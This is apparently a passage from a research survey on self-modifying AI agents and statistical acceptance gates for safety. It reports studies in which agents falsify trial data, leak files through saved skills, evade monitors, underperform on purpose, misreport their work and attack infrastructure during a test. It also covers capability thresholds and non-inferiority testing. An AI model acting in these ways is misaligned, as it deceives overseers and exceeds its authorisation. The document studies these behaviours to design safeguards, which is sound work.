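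In a simulated run of 100 customer-service rounds, the pattern arose on its own. The agent stayed safe until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but by round 60 the agent had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed.

### Tools and skills that carry flaws

An agent that writes a tool for one job will use it on others. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks to test this. In one pair, the agent first extracts an ordinary archive and may save a tool for doing so. It then receives an archive that could contain a file path crafted to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. In slightly more than half of those, the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The study did not compare these agents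 with agents that write a new tool each time, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from reuse.

Tools built from outside code are riskier. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, creating 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often refused 7.28% of the samples. When the prompt told it to assess safety first, it refused 69.0%.

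*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that update themselves with otherwise identical agents that do not. The agents act as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Ordinary requests first push the self-updating agent to be faster or more thorough. Das and colleagues then freeze it and give both agents new tasks, all of which they can complete safely. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only when the caller asked, although removal had previously been the default. Others had turned a rule that suited one job into a rule for all future jobs, and the broader rule overrode the safety instructions at the top of the file.

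The evolving agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed agents. They also committed safety failures attributable to their updates in 316 of 720 tests, while the fixed agents committed none. The difference in safety would be much smaller on ordinary tasks, because an automated search rewrote each test up to five times to find versions on which the evolving agent failed and the fixed one stayed safe. This search largely explains why the fixed agents had no failures.

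The counts across all test versions the search tried are more informative. Evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 versions (32%), and fixed agents failed 833 (24%). The evolving agent alone failed 514 versions and the fixed agent alone failed 242, so self-modification sometimes made the agent safer. Even these counts probably exaggerate the harm, because the search was designed to find it.

Changes to tools and skills were the most dangerous, with failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for operating rules and 37.1% for memory. They were also the hardest to monitor. A monitor that Das and colleagues built to read one model's written reasoning caught about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to rules or memory, but only 54.8% after changes to tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the flaw is in the code the agent calls.

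### Skills learned from harmful work

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent learns partly from malicious tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code) that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard hook. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and leaks the files, although the later request didn't ask for that.

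Mao and colleagues ran 25 such episodes. Each has nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating blocks of three, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the agent's library of saved skills carries over from one task to the next, so a change in behaviour has to come through it. They tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all with the same underlying model:

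| Compared with no skill learning | Combinations out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Completed more harmless tasks | 15 |
| Completed more malicious tasks | 17 |
| Saved at least one unsafe skill | 21 |
| Retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 |
| Caused harm in the new session | 15 |

A skill can contain both a useful procedure and a harmful step, and a gate that scores only usefulness keeps both. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average harm rate in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, and the agents remained about as useful. In a separate test of two combinations, however, the rate was already 16.0% without malicious exposure, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5%. It rose to 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks and to 41.3% after all nine.

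### Losing the ability to learn from correction

A change can leave today's behaviour intact and still make the system harder to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, analyse this with PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), a theory of when a learner can generalise from examples. The relevant quantity is *capacity*, often measured by the VC dimension d: the largest number of cases that a family of models can label in every possible way. With m independent examples, the gap between a model's error on those examples and its error on new cases is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most roughly

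√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m).

If d is 100 and m is 10,000, the bound on the gap is about 0.1. If the system expands itself until d is 10,000, the bound rises to about 1 and guarantees nothing. A model that flexible can memorise every correction as an exception and behave as before in all other cases.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying system keeps the general guarantee if and only if one fixed limit applies to the capacity of every model its changes can reach. Without a limit, changes that are each justified by their utility can make a learnable task unlearnable, a conflict they call the *utility-learning tension*. They propose accepting a change only if it improves validation results and keeps the model's capacity under a cap.

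The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of cases. A system that breaks the limit has no guarantee that it will keep learning, but it may still learn in practice. Large neural networks can already memorise huge amounts of data, yet they often generalise well.

In a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), the same three researchers describe a simpler way for a system to lose correctability. The system learns from task rewards and human corrections, but its self-edits gradually shrink the weight on corrections towards zero. It keeps getting better at its task and still passes familiar tests, while corrections change its behaviour less and less. The researchers support this with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have observed it in deployed systems. A gate could test for this by giving the incumbent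 and the candidate the same small batch of corrections and measuring how much each one's behaviour changes on new cases.

### Repairs that break something else

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of how often a change that fixes one thing damages another. When an agent in the study fails, it writes itself a new rule, and software outside the agent's control decides whether to keep it. Where possible, the software replays up to three failed sessions and up to two "protected" sessions, which include something that previously went well. It accepts the rule if the targeted score rises by at least 0.05 in one failed session and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

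Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. Of these, 420 were accepted and 383 rejected based on replay, and the rest were decided on weaker evidence. Of the 383 rules rejected after replay, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure they targeted but made something else worse. Those 211 were a third of the 631 rules that fixed their target in replay, and a gate that checked only the target would have accepted them all.

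The damage was to task performance, such as calling the wrong tool, not to safety. The study shows that local fixes often have side effects, which could also harm safety if nobody measured it. The count may be too high, because agents vary from run to run and the software compares several scores in up to five sessions, so chance alone would cause some rejections. It may also be too low, because two protected sessions cannot reveal most side effects.

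Rules that had each passed the gate could also do harm together. In one run, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent went from performing slightly better than an unmodified copy to slightly worse.

### When safety holds or improves

None of this makes a trade-off inevitable. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether newer models behave better than their predecessors when a rule stands between them and a target. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios, each in two versions that differ in how firmly the prompt demands the result. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify the laboratory results of the other 25, and one model did falsify them. A panel of AI judges rated each run, and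 the misalignment rate is the share of runs with an intentional violation:

| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Clear of sampling noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 → 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
| GPT (5.1 → 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | No |
| Claude Opus (4.5 → 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | Only the drop in severity |
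| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | No |
| Minimax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | Only the drop in severity |
| Gemini Pro (3.0 → 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% | Only the drop in severity |

The rate rose in four families and fell in five, though only the rises in Grok and GPT are large enough to rule out chance. These are ordinary company releases, which typically include added safety training, and Li and colleagues did not also measure capability. The comparison therefore shows that a newer model may be safer or less safe than the last, but not how self-modification affects safety.

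*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, provides more direct evidence. AI agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while largely preserving general capability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

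For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, which could test and revise their methods, whereas each of the 28 humans had up to eight hours to make one attempt. Capability held steady rather than rising, and all ten failures already had public benchmarks to train against.

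Mao and colleagues have a case in which both scores improved. They tried several ways of managing the saved skills of one agent, OpenClaw, and measured the results in the new session:

| Management of saved skills | Harmful outcomes | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Managed for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based security audit | 4.7% | 60.0% |
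| SafeEvolve, which cuts unsafe steps and retires harmful skills | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with checks on usefulness | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Selection for usefulness alone cut harm by more than half, probably because it also removed bloated or unreliable skills. SecureClaw also reduced harm and increased usefulness. SafeEvolve, which Mao and colleagues propose, had the lowest harm rate but lost the most usefulness. Each figure is based on 150 tasks, so the gap between 4.0% and 5.3% is two tasks and means little. The differences in usefulness are larger and more likely to be real.

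### What decides the direction

Whether selection for capability also improves safety depends largely on whether the harm lowers the system's task score. An agent that deletes the wrong folder usually fails the job, so selection for capability works against that kind of accident. An agent that leaks a file while installing the right Git hook still completes the job, so selection for capability doesn't work against the leak. The same selection can also weaken safeguards that get in the way of the task.

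Li and colleagues asked models to judge their own runs afterwards. GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 violations as unethical, and Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 as unethical. Both models could recognise most of their violations, so more knowledge alone would probably not have prevented them.

Safety also depends on what the system learns from, as the drop from 13.1% to 1.5% in Mao and colleagues' experiment suggests. It depends too on whether an update keeps the conditions that made it appropriate. Many of the failures in SEABench occurred because the agent had saved a sensible shortcut without noting where it applied.

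Developers have the most direct control over whether safety counts in the selection. The automated researchers optimised safety benchmarks from the start, whereas Shao and colleagues addressed safety only after it had declined, and recovered part of the loss. Similarly, in its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models, which it tentatively credits to updated training environments. But it also says that its audits before release had not shown that misalignment this severe was present, and it has since added tests for those behaviours.

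## Absolute thresholds for safety and for dangerous capability

The simplest way to make safety count in the selection is to set an absolute threshold, either for safety or for dangerous capability.

A *safety floor* is the lowest safety score the gate will accept. For a harm rate, the limit is a ceiling. For example, the gate might reject any candidate that deletes files without permission in more than 1% of runs.

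A *dangerous-capability ceiling* is the level of ability at which current safeguards stop being adequate. A coding agent might reach it by learning to break into well-defended computers. The gate doesn't have to reject such a candidate, because the same skill can help defenders find and fix flaws. But it may accept the candidate only with stronger safeguards. If these don't exist yet, development or release has to wait.

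*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) shows why a limit on harm should not depend on the incumbent. The study covers agents that control devices such as home cameras by following written instructions called skills. When developers upgrade an agent's model, they often delete instructions it no longer seems to need. Zhan and colleagues deleted instructions whose removal caused no noticeable loss on permitted tasks, then tested the agents with requests that lacked one required condition, such as a resident's consent to filming. Their gate allows success on permitted tasks to fall by up to 10 percentage points but allows no unauthorised actions.

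With the shortened instructions, the four models carried out between 43 and 108 of 108 unauthorised requests. One of them, Gemma4:31b, had already carried out 36 with the full instructions. A rule that only forbade an increase would have allowed every later version to carry out 36.

### Why a good observed score is not enough

Suppose the ceiling on the harm rate is 1%, and a candidate completes 50 test runs without causing harm. Its observed harm rate is zero, but a candidate with a true rate of 2% would produce the same result with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A gate that checked only the observed rate would therefore accept about a third of candidates whose true harm rate is twice the ceiling.

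The gate should instead compare the ceiling with an *upper confidence bound*, the highest true rate that the results leave plausible. When no run causes harm, the bound is easy to derive. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. A 1% ceiling therefore requires about 300 runs without a failure, and a 0.1% ceiling about 3,000.

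Such a test has little power. A candidate with a true rate of 0.5%, half the ceiling, completes 300 runs without a harmful one only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few harmful runs has more power. With 2,000 runs and at most 12 harmful ones, a candidate exactly at the 1% ceiling passes about 4% of the time, and the candidate at 0.5% passes about 79% of the time. Testers have to fix the number of runs and the number of harmful runs allowed in advance. If they keep adding runs until the result looks good enough, the stated error rate no longer holds.

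The formula also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. In a further test, Zhan and colleagues put a software check between the models and the devices, and none of the four models produced an unauthorised effect in 108 runs. If those runs were independent, the bound would be 2.7%. But they consist of three repetitions of three invalid requests for each of 12 skills, and repeating a request adds little new information. If each skill counts once, the bound on the share of skills that allow an unauthorised effect is about 22%. Zhan and colleagues therefore claim only that their sample contained no unauthorised effects. The design of the check is better evidence, because every protected action has to pass through it.

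### Declines above the floor

A fixed safety floor does not stop a system far above it from getting worse. Suppose the floor is a maximum harm rate of 1%, each test has 3,000 runs, and the incumbent causes harm in three of them. A candidate can cause harm in up to 20 runs and still have an upper confidence bound on its harm rate below 1%. Harm can therefore rise almost sevenfold, in one change or over several, while every version passes. To detect this decline, the gate must also compare the candidate with an earlier version, using a non-inferiority margin. The floor still prevents a series of small declines from exceeding the 1% limit.

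### A floor that rises with capability

A fixed ceiling on the harm *rate* also doesn't hold the amount of harm constant. The expected damage is roughly

damage = N × p × L,

where N is the number of jobs the system does, p is its harm rate and L is the average loss from a harmful event. A more capable system usually gets more jobs and more access, so N and L both tend to rise. If a new version does ten times as many jobs and each harmful event costs three times as much, the ceiling has to fall from 1% to 0.033% to keep expected damage the same. The number of clean runs needed to show this rises from 300 to about 9,000.

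Ten times as many jobs also bring ten times the benefit, so one could argue that only harm per job matters. In that case only L counts, and the ceiling falls to 0.33%. This argument seems reasonable for harms that people can repair or insure against, but it is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because extra benefits elsewhere don't undo it.

Developers of the largest models raise their safety requirements in steps rather than by formula: a model that crosses a dangerous-capability ceiling has to meet a higher standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, applies this approach to sabotage by AI systems. While the risk is only plausible, a developer can argue mainly that its models lack the ability. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need to include monitoring, limits on what models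 can access, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Each gain in capability weakens the argument that a model lacks the ability, so a self-modifying system can lose its safety case even if its behavior gets no worse.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI has published the clearest recent example of a model crossing a capability ceiling. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Neither condition contains a number, so people have to judge, for instance, how many systems count as "many".

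On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. This standard rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the level, because a capability test can easily give too low a result. A model may fail to break into a system because the testers gave it poor tools or prompts, and repeating the same test does not fix that.

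By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the definition. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, the model found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" systems, so OpenAI's conclusion involves some extrapolation, but in the cautious direction.

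The designation delayed Astra but did not stop it. OpenAI postponed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The designation requires protection against misuse by people and against harmful actions the model takes on its own. Protection against the model's own actions is also required during development, which matters for self-modifying systems because they can do damage long before release. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

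Some of the evidence for the new safeguards is hard to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as automatic classifiers, would have to catch the remaining one in twelve. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra never tried to, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs. After 20 runs without an attempted attack, Astra's true rate in such tests could still be as high as 14%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, but without the number of runs, the result can't show that Astra meets any particular ceiling.

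Astra's written reasoning also became less useful for monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could sometimes do so, and it could underperform on purpose without detection. OpenAI released it anyway, pointing out that these were mostly adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. That may have been the right decision. But if monitors are one of the safeguards that make a Critical model acceptable, monitorability needs its own minimum, and good behaviour on other tests should not make up for falling below it.

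### The model that OpenAI did not release

Four weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But it showed more deceptive behaviour than the earlier model, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work.

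A gate that measured only capability might well have accepted this model. The two changes may have a common cause, since an agent that gives up less often has more opportunities to look for a way around a restriction. The press accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal report and contain no test scores, so we don't know how far the model fell short. They mention both a fixed standard and a decline from the previous version, but don't make clear which was the reason for the decision.

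The decision concerned release to users, and Jain said the standard for that is particularly high. A lower standard for internal use is risky when the model has access to the company's systems, and OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra that can block a model before staff use it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that the company will keep the base model and train it further. Models trained from it will need new tests, because training against the failures OpenAI found could remove those specific failures without removing the tendency behind them.

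### Anthropic's ceilings

Anthropic's policy defines several capability ceilings. These are three of them, with the company's own plans for each:

| Capability | Crossed when a model could | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, attack tests and protection of the model's weights |
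| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The same protections over a wider set of uses, plus advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, ambitious security research and outside review |

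Crossing a ceiling can lead to different decisions for different versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. For another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues partly by comparison, noting that it is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

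The AI research ceiling is the most relevant to self-modification and the hardest to measure. Anthropic defines "double the pace" as fitting two years of baseline progress into one. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to AI research. If a baseline year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. The doubling must also plausibly come from automation, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

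METR's November study of Anthropic estimates the speed-up in benchmark scores at 1.9 times. This is just below 2, but the upper end of the 95% interval is well above 2, so the treatment of uncertainty matters. METR's measure does not match Anthropic's definition exactly, so the result doesn't settle whether the company has crossed its ceiling, though it suggests that benchmark growth alone can't rule this out. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says that Anthropic activated part of its policy that month, but it is an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report and too weak a source to support a firmer conclusion.

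Anthropic had already run into this problem in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier AI research threshold but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. That is a sensible response to an uncertain result, because preparing safeguards too early usually does less harm than preparing them too late.

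### A threshold without a fixed consequence

A capability ceiling works in an acceptance rule only if crossing it has a definite consequence. The first versions of Anthropic's policy had one. The company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment.

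Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. If one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research ceiling and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. If competitors are close behind and careless, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause.

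GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its protections. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity says the policy had always allowed for revision, including if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old text read as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

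Both can be right, because the argument about competitors is serious for a company deciding whether to stop altogether but much weaker for the gate of a single self-modifying system, where rejecting a candidate normally just means keeping the incumbent. Developers who adopt capability ceilings from company policies should therefore leave out this exception.

### Who sets the limits, and what a revision does

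At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two officers have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and the trust must also approve it when it relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the AI research ceiling and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust requests it. The company therefore largely sets its own limits and judges its own compliance. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate. In November 2026, its chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and wrote that the risk depends partly on whether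 developers are willing or required to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions fixed ambiguities. Under the July 2026 version, for example, AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the ceiling if other factors slow research enough to keep overall progress constant. AI could therefore be doing much of the work behind that progress without triggering the acceleration test.

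Other changes are harder to classify. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to describe a model that helps moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model to replace world-leading expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification. On its face, though, a model that substantially helped such a team without replacing world-leading expertise could have met the old description but not the new one.

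A company can also loosen its requirements after missing them. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety buffer it had promised, a sixfold scale-up between the tested model and the danger level. The next version of its policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. The company reasonably explained that rushing makes tests worse and that nobody could predict the buffer reliably, and it judged the risk minimal. But a self-modifying system needs some buffer, because it may gain a dangerous ability between tests.

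Revising a test can make a threshold easier or harder to meet even if the number stays the same. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026, after Astra's release, and added the model's results on the new versions to its system card (OpenAI, 2026). An automated gate should likewise run the incumbent on every revised test before it evaluates another candidate. The proposer must not be able to change the limits. Whoever changes them should do so before seeing the next candidate's results, and any candidate already under test should still have to meet the old limits.

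## Non-inferiority margins

A non-inferiority margin catches declines in safety that an absolute floor misses. The gate compares each candidate with a reference version (in this section, the incumbent) and accepts the candidate only when tests show that any loss of safety is smaller than the margin.

The method comes from drug trials. When a life-saving treatment already exists, doctors cannot ethically give patients a placebo instead, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug's maker has to show that it isn't worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a trial starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to refute this. For example, the trial of reteplase, which dissolves blood clots after a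 heart attack, had to rule out a rise in mortality of 1.05 percentage points compared with the older drug streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

The same test works for safety scores. For each safety dimension s (an entry in the list of safety scores), let D_s be the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's. A true score is the average over all the cases that the test cases represent, so testers can only estimate it. Let ε_s be the margin. The gate then tests

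null hypothesis: D_s ≤ −ε_s (the candidate is worse by at least the margin)

alternative: D_s > −ε_s (any loss is smaller than the margin).

The incumbent stays unless the results reject the null hypothesis on every dimension. For a harm rate, where lower is safer, the signs flip and ε_s is the largest increase the gate allows.

A margin of zero is impractical because no finite test can distinguish "no change" from a very small loss. With a zero margin and a 5% error rate, a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent would pass only 5% of the time. Most useful edits have no effect on safety, so the gate would reject nearly all of them and accept almost nothing except clear safety improvements.

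With a positive margin, a candidate can pass even when tests show it is worse than the incumbent. Suppose the margin allows the harm rate to rise by 2 points, and the 95% interval for the actual rise runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points. The candidate passes, although it is almost certainly more harmful. The FDA's guidance includes a similar example. "Non-inferior" therefore means "not unacceptably worse", and small accepted losses can add up over a series of changes.

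### Three rules for the same results

Gates often use rules that look like a non-inferiority test but aren't. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two such rules with the real test. In the table, D̂ is the observed difference in scores, σ is its standard error, and z is 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% error rate. The last two columns apply to a candidate whose true change is −0.20, with a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10:

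| Rule | Accepts if | Observed change needed | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | −0.05 or better | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε | −0.214 or better | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε | +0.114 or better | 0.083% |

This candidate has lost four times as much safety as the margin allows, and the no-detected-harm rule accepts it more than half the time. The rule rejects a candidate only when the data prove that its loss of safety exceeds the margin. A developer who releases a model after reporting "no statistically significant decline in safety" is following this rule.

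The no-detected-harm rule also rewards bad testing. If the developer runs a quarter as many cases, the standard error doubles to 0.20 and the chance of acceptance rises to 81%. Under the non-inferiority rule, that chance stays below 1%.

The point-estimate rule does better in this example, but it doesn't let testers set the risk of accepting an inferior candidate. A candidate exactly at the margin passes about half the time, however many cases they run. Self-Harness and the self-healing harness both compare observed scores in this way, without allowing for random variation.

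The non-inferiority rule makes it harder for a candidate to pass by luck, but it needs much more data. With a standard error of 0.10, a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent must appear 0.114 safer in testing to pass, which happens only 13% of the time. With 25 times as many cases, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the same candidate passes about 80% of the time.

Zhang, Wu and Qian also ran a simulation in which they knew the true scores. They tested a candidate on 32 slices (parts of a test set, such as languages or groups of customers), with 512 cases in each and a margin of 0.02. The candidate was better than the incumbent on 31 slices and worse by 0.022 on the other, just beyond the margin. Over 20,000 trials, the no-detected-harm rule accepted the candidate 99.7% of the time, the point-estimate rule 41% and the non-inferiority rule 2.6%.

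The 99.7% acceptance rate is partly due to a correction for testing many slices. With 32 slices, some will look bad by chance, so the simulated rule required stronger evidence before raising an alarm on any of them. This protects good candidates from false alarms but makes real harm easier to miss. With a single slice, the same rule accepted the bad candidate 92.7% of the time. That candidate exceeded the margin by only 0.002, so accepting it would have done little extra damage. The earlier example is more worrying because the loss is four times the margin.

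### Several dimensions and several candidates

A gate that requires a candidate to pass on every dimension doesn't need the stricter thresholds that statisticians usually apply when they run many tests. Suppose each test has a 5% error rate and a candidate breaks the margin on one of eight dimensions. The candidate can get through the gate only if it passes the test on that dimension, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other seven tests can only lower its chances. The gate's total error rate is therefore at most 5%, regardless of the number of dimensions or any correlation between their results.

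This is called an *intersection-union test*. The gate computes a p-value for each dimension (roughly, the chance of results at least this good if the candidate did break the margin) and accepts the candidate only if the largest is 5% or less. Zhang, Wu and Qian say that the test is standard statistics and that they are only applying it to model updates.

The cost is power, because a good candidate also has to pass every test. If it has an independent 90% chance on each of eight dimensions, it passes all eight only 43% of the time. Zhang, Wu and Qian measured the effect with a simulated candidate that was slightly better than the incumbent (by 0.01) on every slice:

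| Cases per slice | Accepted with 1 slice | With 8 slices | With 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An unnecessary correction for the number of slices lowers acceptance further. Dividing the 5% error rate by 32 cut acceptance at 32 slices and 512 cases from 24% to zero. Correlated results raise acceptance, because a good candidate's chance failures then tend to fall on the same cases in every slice. When all the slices shared the same random variation, acceptance rose from 24% to 96%. A gate may get some of this benefit by scoring each run on several safety dimensions.

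Searching over candidates does require a correction, because there a single lucky pass is enough. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a library of 100 candidates that all broke the margin. They tested each one at the 5% level and released any that passed. In 97.5% of trials, the gate released a harmful candidate. This matters for self-modifying systems because their proposers can produce candidates by the hundred. There are three ways to deal with it:

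- Divide the error rate among the candidates. With 0.05% for each of 100, harmful releases fell to 3.0%.
- Fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. The gate can only accept a bad candidate if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a badly chosen order can stop the search before it reaches a good candidate.
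- Let the proposer search freely on development cases, choose one candidate, and test only that one on fresh cases.

Choosing one candidate in advance is the simplest approach and probably suits most self-modifying systems. It works only if a failed test ends the attempt. If the proposer sees which dimension failed, repairs the candidate and tries again on the same cases, it is using the test set to search for a candidate that passes, and the 5% error rate no longer holds. The repaired version needs new cases, or a testing plan that allowed for repeated attempts from the start.

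A correct test at the 5% level gives a bad candidate at most a 5% chance of passing, but more than 5% of the accepted candidates can be bad. That share depends on the test's power and on how many of the proposals are bad. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposals are bad, each sitting exactly at the margin, and 100 are good. If each is tested on fresh cases, the gate accepts 45 bad ones. With 80% power, it also accepts 80 good ones, so 36% of the accepted changes are bad. With 24% power, as in the simulation with 32 slices, it accepts only 24 good ones, and the bad share rises to 65%.

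### How many cases the test needs

Zhang, Wu and Qian give a formula for a number of paired cases per dimension that is always sufficient.

n_s ≥ W_s² / (2γ_s²) × [√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β)]²

Here W_s is the width of the range of possible differences on a single case. The slack γ_s = D_s + ε_s is the distance between the candidate's true change and the limit. α is the error rate, K is the number of dimensions, and 1 − β is the power.

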